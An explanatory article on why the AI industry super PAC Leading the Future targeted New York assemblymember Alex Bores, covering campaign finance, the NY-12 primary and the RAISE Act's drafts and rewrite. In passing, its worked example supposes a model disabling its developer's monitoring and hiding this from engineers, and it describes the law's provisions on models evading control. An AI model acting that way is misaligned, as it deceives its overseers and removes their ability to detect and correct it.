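# Why the AI super PAC Leading the Future made Alex Bores its first target

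## Bores, his district and the super PAC

Leading the Future is a network of US political committees that AI investors and executives launched in August 2025. Its backers pledged $100 million to help elect candidates who want a single set of national AI rules and to defeat candidates they see as slowing the technology down. In November 2025 the group named Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, as its first target. Bores had co-written the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which puts safety and reporting duties on the largest AI developers, and was running for Congress in New York's 12th district (NY-12), in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another assemblymember, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

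The group's reasons for choosing Bores are separate from the reasons he lost. He ran against Lasher, who had the retiring congressman's endorsement, and six other Democrats. The attack may also have served as a warning to lawmakers elsewhere who were writing AI bills, regardless of its effect on the vote in Manhattan.

### Super PACs and independent expenditures

A political action committee, or PAC, raises money to influence elections. An ordinary PAC can give limited amounts to candidates, and the contributions it receives are also limited. A super PAC can accept unlimited contributions from individuals, companies, trade unions and other PACs, according to *Registering as a Super PAC* by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law. But a super PAC cannot give anything to federal candidates, whether as cash, goods and services, or advertising that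 it plans with the campaign.

Super PACs exist to make independent expenditures. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines an independent expenditure as spending on a message that "expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate" and that the spender did not arrange with any candidate or party. The word "defeat" beside a candidate's photograph counts as express advocacy. An advertisement without any such word also counts if a reasonable person could read it only as urging the candidate's election or defeat.

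To decide whether an advertisement is independent, the FEC looks at who paid for it, what it was about and what contact the payer had with a campaign. Even without a formal agreement, it is coordination if a candidate suggested the advertisement or if a consultant who had recently worked for the campaign passed the campaign's plans to the payer. Outsiders may use anything a campaign has already made public on a website or in a speech. In NY-12, Leading the Future could therefore spend any amount attacking Bores so long as it did not plan the advertisements with one of his opponents, and groups supporting Bores could not plan theirs with him.

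Voters and reporters can partly trace this money. Each advertisement must name whoever paid for it and state that no candidate authorised it, and committees must report the spending to the FEC, in some cases within 24 or 48 hours. Money is much harder to trace through a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that can campaign on issues without disclosing its donors. Both Leading the Future and the rival network that backed Bores have one.

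### Leading the Future at its launch

The network went public on 25 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) listed early backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor; OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna; and the AI search company Perplexity. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) also named the investors Ron Conway of SV Angel and Joe Lonsdale of 8VC. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir, the data-analysis company where Bores once worked.

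The filings show that most of the money came from fewer people than that list suggests. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online tracker of the network's money, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million three days before the launch and another $12.5 million in February 2026. The Brockmans each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. These four people supplied $75 million of the roughly $81 million that the network's super PACs reported raising for the 2026 elections, including $50 million before the group named Bores. Conway gave $500,000 in October 2025. Lonsdale is not among the top donors. He may have given a smaller sum, or given to the nonprofit, where the public would not see it.

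In its launch press release, Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", along with "those who support that agenda", so its targets included people as well as policies from the start (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon*). Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, complained of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". "Patchwork" is the industry's word for AI laws that differ from state to state. The industry prefers federal preemption, a national law or policy that overrides or blocks state laws.

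Congress had nearly preempted state AI regulation a few months earlier. The House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a larger bill, with support from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, but the Senate removed it after objections from both parties. States remained free to legislate, and Leading the Future said it would begin work in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. New York was an obvious choice even before Bores entered the congressional race, because its legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June.

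Moffatt and Vlasto come from opposite parties. Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and runs Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Vlasto worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and former governor Andrew Cuomo. He is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Conway, who had given Fairshake $500,000, broke with it that year over Brown in an angry email to Andreessen Horowitz's founders and other crypto figures. Sludge (2025) recounted the quarrel and noted that Conway was now helping to fund the same people's AI super PAC.

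Most of the network's election spending goes through affiliates. Think Big works in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. According to the Revolving Door Project, Think Big registered in October 2025 and American Mission in August 2025. A later committee, Building the Future, supports candidates who favour data centres. Build American AI is the network's nonprofit. The affiliates raise little themselves. Think Big reported $5.5 million in contributions and $18.7 million in spending, so most of its money must have come from the lead committee.

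According to Citation Needed, the division by party was meant to let the same donors support friendly candidates on both sides. Disclosure rules are probably another reason. An advertisement has to name the committee that paid for it, and a Manhattan Democrat who looked up Think Big would find a committee that spends only on Democratic races. The same donors' money for Republicans was spent under another name. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that the network's super PACs also evaded disclosure by routing payments through shell companies.

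### Brockman's money and OpenAI

Press coverage has often tied Leading the Future to OpenAI because of the Brockmans' $25 million. OpenAI rejected the link on 1 June 2026, three weeks before the primary, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said that no outside political group speaks for it, that it had given nothing to any super PAC, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also said that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations".

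The filings support the claim about super PAC donations, since they list the Brockmans, not OpenAI, as donors. The claim of distance is less well supported. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* pointed out that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had advised on setting up the network, a role the June statement left out. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that Lehane "was consulted" at the start and said he had no current involvement. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a May text message that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. He later said that the corporate funders "all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto.

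Both organisations denied this. Leading the Future said that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received OpenAI money, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone make the decisions. Outsiders cannot check the denial for Build American AI, which keeps its donors private. But Leamer also said that his money comes from Leading the Future, so "OpenAI" may have been his shorthand for the Brockmans. The public evidence shows that OpenAI's president and his wife paid for nearly a third of the network and that a senior OpenAI executive helped at its founding, but it does not show that the company chose Bores as a target.

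### Alex Bores

Bores, who was 35 at the time of the primary, grew up on Manhattan's Upper East Side. He studied industrial relations and economics at Cornell University and later earned a master's in computer science at Georgia Tech, specialising in machine learning. He joined Palantir in 2014 as a data scientist and later led some of its work for the US government, including a project that helped the Department of Justice investigate pharmacies overprescribing opioids. After leaving in 2019, he worked at two smaller technology companies. He won his Assembly seat in November 2022 and took office in January 2023. His district runs from the Upper East Side through Midtown. In *The Nation* a week before the primary, Bores (2026) described himself as the first Democrat with a computer science degree elected to any office in New York State.

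His years at Palantir were harder to present to Democratic voters. The company has a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Bores says he quit because Palantir renewed that contract, and he made his resignation a central part of his campaign. City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) noted that he left well after scrutiny of the company had begun. Bores answers that he never worked on the ICE contract, and that he declined to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did handle. City & State (2026) reported that defence in January, when Think Big made Palantir the subject of its second advertisement against him. The network behind the advertisement had a Palantir co-founder among its early backers. In February, Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate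 Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) reported conflicting accounts of his departure, and Bores disputed that report.

### An open seat in Manhattan

Jerrold Nadler, a 78-year-old Democrat first elected to the House in 1992, announced in early September 2025 that he would not run again. He told *The New York Times* that watching Joe Biden's shortened 2024 campaign had persuaded him of "the necessity for generational change in the party". Roll Call's *Nadler won’t seek reelection to Manhattan House seat* (2025) included the remark and a forecast of a hard-fought primary.

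Manhattan's Democrats would in effect choose the district's next member of Congress in the primary, because Nadler had beaten his Republican opponent by 80% to 19% in 2024 and New York allows only a party's registered members to vote in its primary. Lasher went on to win the general election in November 2026. The vacancy had drawn Bores, the author of a state law, into a federal race, where Leading the Future's super PACs could spend without limit.

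NY-12 runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per head of any congressional district, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Since new boundaries took effect in 2022 it has taken in both the Upper West Side, Lasher's base, and the Upper East Side, where Bores lives. Nearly 20 people were running at one stage, by the count of the local news site West Side Rag. Eight remained on the ballot, and Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* identified four as the leaders in polls, fundraising and press attention:

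- **Micah Lasher**, an assemblymember since January 2025, had worked for Nadler, for the former mayor Michael Bloomberg and for Governor Kathy Hochul. Many saw him as Nadler's heir apparent.
- **Alex Bores** was the candidate most closely associated with AI regulation.
- **George Conway**, a lawyer, co-founded the Lincoln Project, a group that opposes Donald Trump. He is a different person from Ron Conway, the investor who gave to Leading the Future.
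- **Jack Schlossberg**, a writer with a large social media following, is a grandson of President John F. Kennedy.

Christopher Diep, Laura Dunn, Nina Schwalbe and Patrick Timmins also ran. The candidates broadly agreed about the cost of living and resisting Trump, so much of the difference between them lay in their personal histories. Lasher had the stronger ties to the party's leading figures. Nadler endorsed him in February, and Hochul, who had signed the RAISE Act, also backed him.

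Bores also had support from a network that received AI money. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up the Public First network in 2025 to counter Leading the Future. The network's affiliate for Democratic races, Jobs and Democracy PAC, supported Bores. In February 2026 Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic said the nonprofit could not use the gift for federal election activity, so the $20 million should not be counted as money spent on Bores.

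### Dates

- **June 2025:** Both houses of New York's legislature pass the RAISE Act.
- **25 August 2025:** Leading the Future launches, with New York among its first four states.
- **1 September 2025:** News breaks that Nadler will retire.
- **October 2025:** Bores enters the race for NY-12. Think Big registers as a super PAC.
- **November 2025:** Leading the Future names Bores as the first candidate it will try to defeat.
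- **December 2025:** Hochul signs a weakened version of the RAISE Act.
- **9 February 2026:** Nadler endorses Lasher.
- **1 June 2026:** OpenAI publishes its statement distancing itself from Leading the Future.
- **23 June 2026:** Lasher wins the Democratic primary, and Bores finishes second.

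## What the RAISE Act required and how it changed

When Leading the Future named Bores in November 2025, Governor Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act. The version before her banned companies from releasing AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. By the primary in June 2026, New York had replaced it with a milder version based on a California law. Published descriptions of the act often contradict each other because they describe different versions.

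On 19 December 2025, Hochul signed the stronger June text unchanged, on condition that legislators would rewrite it in the new year. She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The rewritten act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The drafts of March and June 2025

Bores introduced the bill on 5 March 2025 with a memo listing four things that AI companies should do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. By the time the legislature voted, the bill no longer included the outside review or the protection for employees, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

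The original text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and reported any breach of the act, and the developer would have had to publish the report with limited redactions. Companies could not retaliate against employees who warned of a serious risk. A company planning a model that would make it a large developer had to write a safety plan before training began. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 5% of what the developer had spent on computing to train its largest models, and later violations up to 15%.

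A revised bill that the New York State Senate printed on 3 June replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. This lowered the maximums for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on computing. The revised bill kept the audits and the employee protections, but the next draft, printed on 9 June, dropped both, along with the duty to plan before training. Both houses passed that version three days later, according to PolicyRisk's *S 6953* (2025), a record of the bill's progress.

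The last draft also reduced developers' responsibility for what other people did with their models. In earlier drafts, harm by a human user could count against the developer if the developer's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The last draft required those activities to be a substantial factor in the harm. It also required the user's conduct to be a foreseeable result that better design or security could reasonably have prevented.

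Cost was one reason for dropping the audits. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) mentioned concerns about their cost to developers and their effectiveness. Bores's office said the employee protections were removed because it believed New York's labour law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct. The printed bills do not show which company asked for which change, but most of the important changes eased the burden on developers, which suggests their comments were reaching the sponsors.

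Some accounts of the bill still included the audits after the sponsors had removed them. WRVO (2025), a public radio station, listed a third-party review among the bill's requirements four days after it passed. In December, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm alert, described a yearly independent audit as part of the signed law. Neither the text that passed nor the text that replaced it requires an independent audit.

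### What the legislature passed

The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied only to "large developers" of "frontier models". A frontier model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million. The bill also covered distilled models, which a company trains on a larger model's outputs, if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. A large developer was one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. MultiState expected the bill to cover a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

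Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol. It had to describe protections against mass harm, defences against theft and misuse, and tests for dangerous abilities, including whether the model could evade human control. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give state officials a fuller one on request. It also had to keep its test results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was in use plus five years.

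Besides paperwork, the bill required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and barred them from releasing a model if doing so would create such a risk. The attorney general could have asked a court to decide whether a release was unreasonably risky, even if the company had followed its own plan. The bill did not require the state to approve models in advance, and it did not give private citizens a right to sue.

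### Hochul's rewrite

New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after it has passed, using what are called chapter amendments. The governor and legislative leaders agree on the changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature then passes a second bill containing them. No formal rule requires legislators to honor the agreement, but MultiState knew of no case in which they had broken one. It estimated that Hochul had used chapter amendments to change about one in seven of the bills sent to her.

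The legislature customarily holds a bill until the governor asks for it, and the RAISE Act did not reach Hochul until December. In her approval message, she wrote that the June text "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) described her opening offer as almost a verbatim copy of California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which had become law earlier that year. She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill without such a rewrite.

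Legislators accepted California's framework but won back some of what they had passed. They restored the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Hochul had proposed extending to 15 days, and kept the duty to report an incident that a company only reasonably believes has happened. They also got a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) to oversee the law, and maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million, where Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million. They lost the ban on unsafe releases and the test based on computing costs.

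Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and a month after Leading the Future named Bores its first target, though the timing alone does not show that either influenced her terms. Bores sponsored the second bill in the Assembly, which repealed the text he had passed, according to the New York State Assembly's *A09449*.

According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the December law would take effect on 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the amending act, which postponed the start to 2027, on 27 March. The stricter June text therefore seems to have been nominally in force for just over a week.

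The amending act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the June provisions. The table compares both versions with SB 53.

| | June 2025 text, signed unchanged in December 2025 | Amended act, signed in March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | Those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100m on computing for such models | Those training a model with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for those with revenue above $500m a year | Same two groups |
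| **Safety plan** | Protocol that would appropriately reduce the risk of mass harm | Framework describing "in detail" how a large developer handles ten subjects | Similar framework, with looser wording |
| **Harm in question** | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1bn in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1bn in damage, in one incident | Same as the amended act |
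| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk |
| **Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk** | Yes | No | No |
| **Maximum fines** | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m | $1m per violation |
| **Responsible office** | Attorney general, with reports also going to the homeland security division | DFS office receives reports and writes rules, and the attorney general sues | Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
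| **Start** | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

The switch from computing costs to revenue matters most for young companies. Suppose a start-up has raised billions of dollars, spent $300 million on training a model and earned $40 million from customers. The June text would have applied to it in full. Under the amended act, it would have to report serious incidents and publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as intended uses and supported languages, but it would not need a safety framework. The main penalty clause covers only large developers, so the start-up would break the law by hiding an incident but would not face that clause's fines.

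City & State reported that the sponsors had preferred a test based on computing costs for this reason, and because a revenue test could miss Chinese developers. But MultiState thought both tests covered the most advanced companies. A model no longer counts as a frontier model merely because a company made it by distillation. Companies that only use or build on other firms' models have no duties under the amended act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

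The amended act requires more than the June text in a few respects. A large developer has to explain how it manages risks from models it uses internally and has not released, and send the DFS office regular summaries of its assessments, normally every three months. If it materially changes its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the company largely decides what goes into the framework. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its published promises. Under the June text, a court could also have found a release too dangerous regardless of what the company had promised.

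### How each version defined the harm

The June bill set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, though reports usually left out the injuries. The final law lowered the first figure to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The lower figure came from California and entered New York law with the amending act in March 2026, so it was not in the text Hochul signed in December.

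Under the June text, the harm counted as "critical harm" only if a large developer's use, storage or release of a model caused or materially enabled it. The harm also had to result from either someone using the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

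The amended act uses the term "catastrophic risk" for a foreseeable and material risk of such an event. The weapons route now requires "expert-level assistance" from the model. The act names the crimes that count, which are murder, assault, extortion and theft, and adds cyberattacks. It also adds a third route, in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. But the deaths, injuries or damage must all come from a single incident, and a fall in a company's share value does not count as damage. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

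Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 meant that more events could meet the definition, but it did not make the law stricter overall. The amended act uses the definition to determine what a company has to assess and report, rather than to limit what it can release, as the June text did.

### A worked example: stolen model weights

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that intruders have copied its newest model's weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The company's tests had shown that, without those safeguards, the model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Nobody has been hurt so far.

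Under the June text, the theft of weights was a "safety incident" if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The test results would very probably have met that standard. The company would have had until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services what had happened, when, and why it qualified. If the company had not reported the theft, the attorney general could have sought a court order and a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation.

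Under the amended act, the company would not have to report the theft, because stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". The attorney general could still sue the company for up to $1 million if it had failed to follow the security measures in its own framework.

Suppose that three weeks later someone uses the stolen model to make a pathogen, and a laboratory worker falls ill. Once the company has good reason to believe this has happened, it has 72 hours to tell the DFS office. If it discovers more people are in imminent danger, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. In California it would have 15 days to make the ordinary report and the same 24 hours to report the emergency.

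The two versions of New York's act are more alike when the model itself misbehaves. If a model disabled the company's monitoring during ordinary work and hid this from engineers, either version could require a report within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the episode showed an increased risk of mass harm. The amended act exempts the report from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would not see it. From 2028, the DFS office will publish anonymised totals each year.

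*Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), the sponsors' press release on the day of the signing, presents the 72-hour deadline as one of their main gains over California. Companies will have to report much faster in New York. But the rewrite also shortened the list of incidents the deadline covers, dropping the theft of a dangerous model when no one has been injured yet, a case in which early warning would be especially useful.

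### The remaining differences from California

New York's law is now close to California's SB 53, and the largest developers will have complied with SB 53 for a year by the time New York's law takes effect. Apart from faster reporting and higher fines for repeat violations, most of what New York adds concerns the DFS office. Large developers have to register with the office every two years and pay its running costs. Privately held developers also have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. Companies that fail to file face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

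The office can also write rules, a power that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) lists among the law's main features. The act lets the office consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York's law could diverge from California's again without another vote by the legislature.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report safety risks. Bores's original memo had treated this protection as essential, but the RAISE Act does not include it. Many employees of the major developers are protected anyway, because most of those companies are based in California.

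### What the industry opposed

R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter, objected to the duties that applied before a model's release. It argued that developers make progress by testing and revising quickly, which a rigid set of steps before release would obstruct. It also warned that companies would spend their time on checklists that new technology might soon make irrelevant, leaving consumers less protected. The rewrite partly met this objection by removing the release ban, but developers still have to publish a report before or when they release a model.

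The same letter objected that the bill held developers responsible when other people misused their models, even through applications that someone else had built. This described the early drafts more accurately than the text that passed, which used a narrower test of foreseeable and preventable misuse. No version let victims sue under the act. But developers had to anticipate misuse when designing safeguards, and the attorney general could have sought a fine if those safeguards were inadequate.

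Other objections were about differences between states' AI laws, which are also central to Leading the Future's case against such laws. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, welcomed the rewrite as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". Bores, by contrast, told City & State that some in the industry had tried to treat SB 53 as the ceiling for AI safety law, and that New York had shown it was "merely a first step".

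Bores's Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, soon tried to go further. On 15 May 2026 he introduced a bill, printed by the New York State Senate (2026), that would bring back yearly outside checks on large developers. Companies could at first choose their own verifier, provided that neither had a financial stake in the other, but from 2029 they would have to use one accredited by the DFS office. An Assembly version followed in July, after Bores had lost the primary. Gounardes also introduced a second bill on 15 May, which would direct the office to set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, according to the summary in LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). That would restore some of what the June text had contained, because companies could no longer decide for themselves how much safety to promise. Both bills went to the Senate's technology committee.

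## The reasons Leading the Future gave

Leading the Future announced on 17 November 2025 that it would try to defeat Bores, and gave the RAISE Act as its reason. The group called the act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would hold the country back and "open the door for China" to take the lead in AI (*The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, Politico Magazine, March 2026). *Move Over Crypto Bros, the AI PACs Are Here*, published by Gizmodo soon after the statement's release, quoted more of it. The group also called the act "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" American AI companies, and said the country needed "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework".

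Hochul had not yet signed anything, so the group was objecting to the stricter June text. It had made much of its argument before the dispute with Bores. In the press release for its August launch, before Nadler announced his retirement, the group had already warned about innovation and China. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the group would side with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who shared the industry's view of regulation.

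In 2026 Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, focused more on criticizing Bores himself. He grouped Bores with people who believe AI may end in catastrophe, and accused Anthropic and its investors of buying Bores a seat in Congress.

### The patchwork argument

A developer normally offers one model to the whole country, so each new state AI law adds rules that model has to meet. In November 2025 the two most important state measures differed. California had just enacted SB 53, and the New York bill awaiting Governor Hochul's signature had different definitions, deadlines and fines.

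Some of these differences would have been easy for companies to handle. After a serious incident, a developer could have met both deadlines by reporting to each state within New York's 72 hours. The release ban was a bigger problem. A developer could have satisfied California by publishing and following a safety framework, and still faced a lawsuit in New York over the same model. It might have withheld the model from New Yorkers, or from everyone if treating New York separately was too expensive. In that case, a New York court would in effect have decided for the whole country. This is the best argument for calling the June text part of a patchwork, but it became much weaker when Hochul's rewrite dropped the ban.

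Leading the Future did not estimate the cost in the passages that Gizmodo and Politico Magazine quoted. The cost would depend on how many states passed laws and how much those laws differed. Two laws covering the same few very large developers would probably add little to the cost of building a frontier model, but thirty could add a great deal. The argument was therefore partly a forecast of what other states would do.

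Matsui (2025), a House Democrat from California, disputed the general argument in a letter nine days after the group named Bores as its target. She cited SB 53 as a law that protected the public without slowing innovation or overburdening smaller developers, and that could fit into a federal framework if the government adopted one. Her example is a better defence of the final RAISE Act than of the June text, which went well beyond SB 53.

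Some people outside the industry also wanted a single standard. Third Way, a centrist policy group, supported a federal safety framework but opposed the Republican plans to block state laws. Its director of technology policy, Whittaker (2025), said in *Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws* that those plans had "missed the mark".

However, Congress had not written a national framework. Gizmodo remarked that having no rules would also be consistent. According to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, companies tried twice in 2025 to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and failed both times. Federal legislation was still stalled in June 2026, when Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that he saw "little energy being spent on actually writing those standards".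 Without state laws, the largest developers would have had few binding safety rules to follow in the meantime.

### What Bores wanted from Congress

Bores agrees with the group that a federal law would be best. He told Politico Magazine that he took up AI legislation in 2024 partly because Washington was making little progress. The Biden administration had obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, and he thought Congress was unlikely to make them binding.

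In February 2026, Bores published a plan for federal AI law. According to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026), it included independent safety tests for powerful models, mandatory reports of cybersecurity incidents, company reports on how AI was changing jobs, and an "AI dividend" paid for by taxing large AI companies.

He did not think states should wait for such a law. When President Trump said in December 2025 that he would move against state AI regulation, Gounardes and Bores (2025) accused him in *Trump's Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway* of letting technology billionaires make "massive profits" with "zero consideration for the risks".

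The patchwork argument therefore explains the group's opposition to Bores's bill better than its opposition to his campaign. If Bores had won, he would have left the New York legislature for Congress, where he could not pass state laws and where Leading the Future says AI rules belong. He could, however, have voted against federal preemption and pushed for a national law much stricter than the industry wanted. Those are plausible reasons for an AI company's investors to oppose him, but they concern the content of federal law rather than the patchwork of state laws.

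### Innovation and jobs

The word "handcuff" referred to the act's supposed effect on American AI companies. In its first advertisement against Bores, in December, the group also said the act would "cost New York jobs".

The release ban is again the best support for this claim. The June text set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable risk", so a developer could not have been sure before a release that a court would agree with its judgement. A cautious company might have delayed useful products. Hochul, who did not oppose AI regulation, also complained that the bill was not specific enough. The fines could have hurt the smallest companies the bill covered. For a developer that had only just passed $100 million in computing costs, the maximum fine for a first violation was about a tenth of what it had spent on computing for its frontier models.

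The claim about jobs is weaker. Most of the developers that the act covered have their headquarters in California, and the act imposed no duties on New York businesses that merely used AI. New York would have lost many jobs only if the act had led developers to shrink their offices there or withhold their best models from customers in the state. Either was possible, but when the group made the claim, even SB 53, the closest comparison, had not taken effect, so nobody could point to jobs lost because of such a law.

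Common Dreams reported that Bores called the bill "light-touch" and said it set "basic guardrails". "Light-touch" fairly describes the amended act, but it is a generous description of the earlier bill, which let the attorney general ask a court to stop a release.

Bores had a better answer in how he wrote the bill. He revised it repeatedly with contacts in the AI industry and dropped the outside audits that companies particularly disliked. A startup founder close to him told Politico Magazine about warning him at the time, "Brother, these are not your friends." Bores compared the remaining disclosure rules to what the public had needed from tobacco companies, which knew that their products caused cancer and denied it. That comparison supports making companies publish their test results, but it is a weaker argument for the release ban, the part of the bill most likely to slow a developer down.

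Bores also argued that regulation does not have to slow innovation. He told NOTUS that concern about AI was "not a call to throw the baby out with the bathwater".

### China

The argument about China depends on the claim about innovation. If the RAISE Act delayed American models and Chinese developers faced no similar delay, China would gain time. Supporters of this view see AI as a close race, so they think even a delay of a few months could matter militarily and economically.

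Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said in a statement to NOTUS that groups that wanted to "open the door for China" would put the economy, children and communities at risk of exploitation. The White House made a similar argument in Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, claiming that they made it harder for the United States to win its "race with adversaries for supremacy", according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*.

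The June text, however, included a test based on computing costs, which the rewrite dropped, that could have covered Chinese developers that earn little in the United States. It also required companies to guard their models against theft and to report the theft of a dangerous one. Stealing an American model could save a Chinese group years of work, so these security rules might have protected the American lead as well as public safety.

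Neither feature proves that the act would have helped the United States overall. A company can have good security without a state law, and New York would have had difficulty enforcing its rules against a developer in China. But in its argument, Leading the Future considered only the act's burden on American developers.

Other decisions may have mattered more to the AI race with China. NOTUS reported that Trump allowed Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips to China in late 2025, and it counted the decision as a major win for the industry. Leading the Future did not make that decision, and some of its donors may have disliked it. Still, access to advanced chips probably affects what Chinese companies can build more directly than the wording of New York's reporting rules does. Bores included international coordination in his plan for Congress, and Axios reported that he wanted the United States to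 work with its allies on standards that would prevent an AI arms race.

### "Uninformed" and "ideological"

In comments that Gizmodo reprinted, Bores responded to the word "uninformed" by listing his master's degree in computer science, two patents and nearly a decade in the technology industry. If the group's backers were "scared of people who understand their business", he said, they were "telling on themselves". He asked for donations in an X post about "Trump mega-donors writing all tech policy".

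His answer works if the group meant he did not understand AI. The Nation (2026), a left-wing magazine, also called his proposals for Congress more comprehensive than most members' work on the subject, though its writer did not agree with all of them. But the group had applied the word to state laws, and a qualified person can write an unclear bill. Hochul's complaint about specificity is better evidence for the charge than anything in Bores's education. The long negotiations with industry are evidence against it, since companies had several chances to point out anything the sponsors had misunderstood.

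It is hard to test whether the bill was "politically motivated", because any elected official benefits from passing a popular law. The New Republic cited a June 2025 poll in which 84% of respondents supported the RAISE Act, so a politician looking for a popular cause might well have chosen AI safety. Bores may have had ambitions for higher office, but the dates make it unlikely that he wrote the bill for an open race in NY-12. He introduced it in March 2025 and the legislature passed it in June, nearly three months before Nadler announced that he was leaving Congress.

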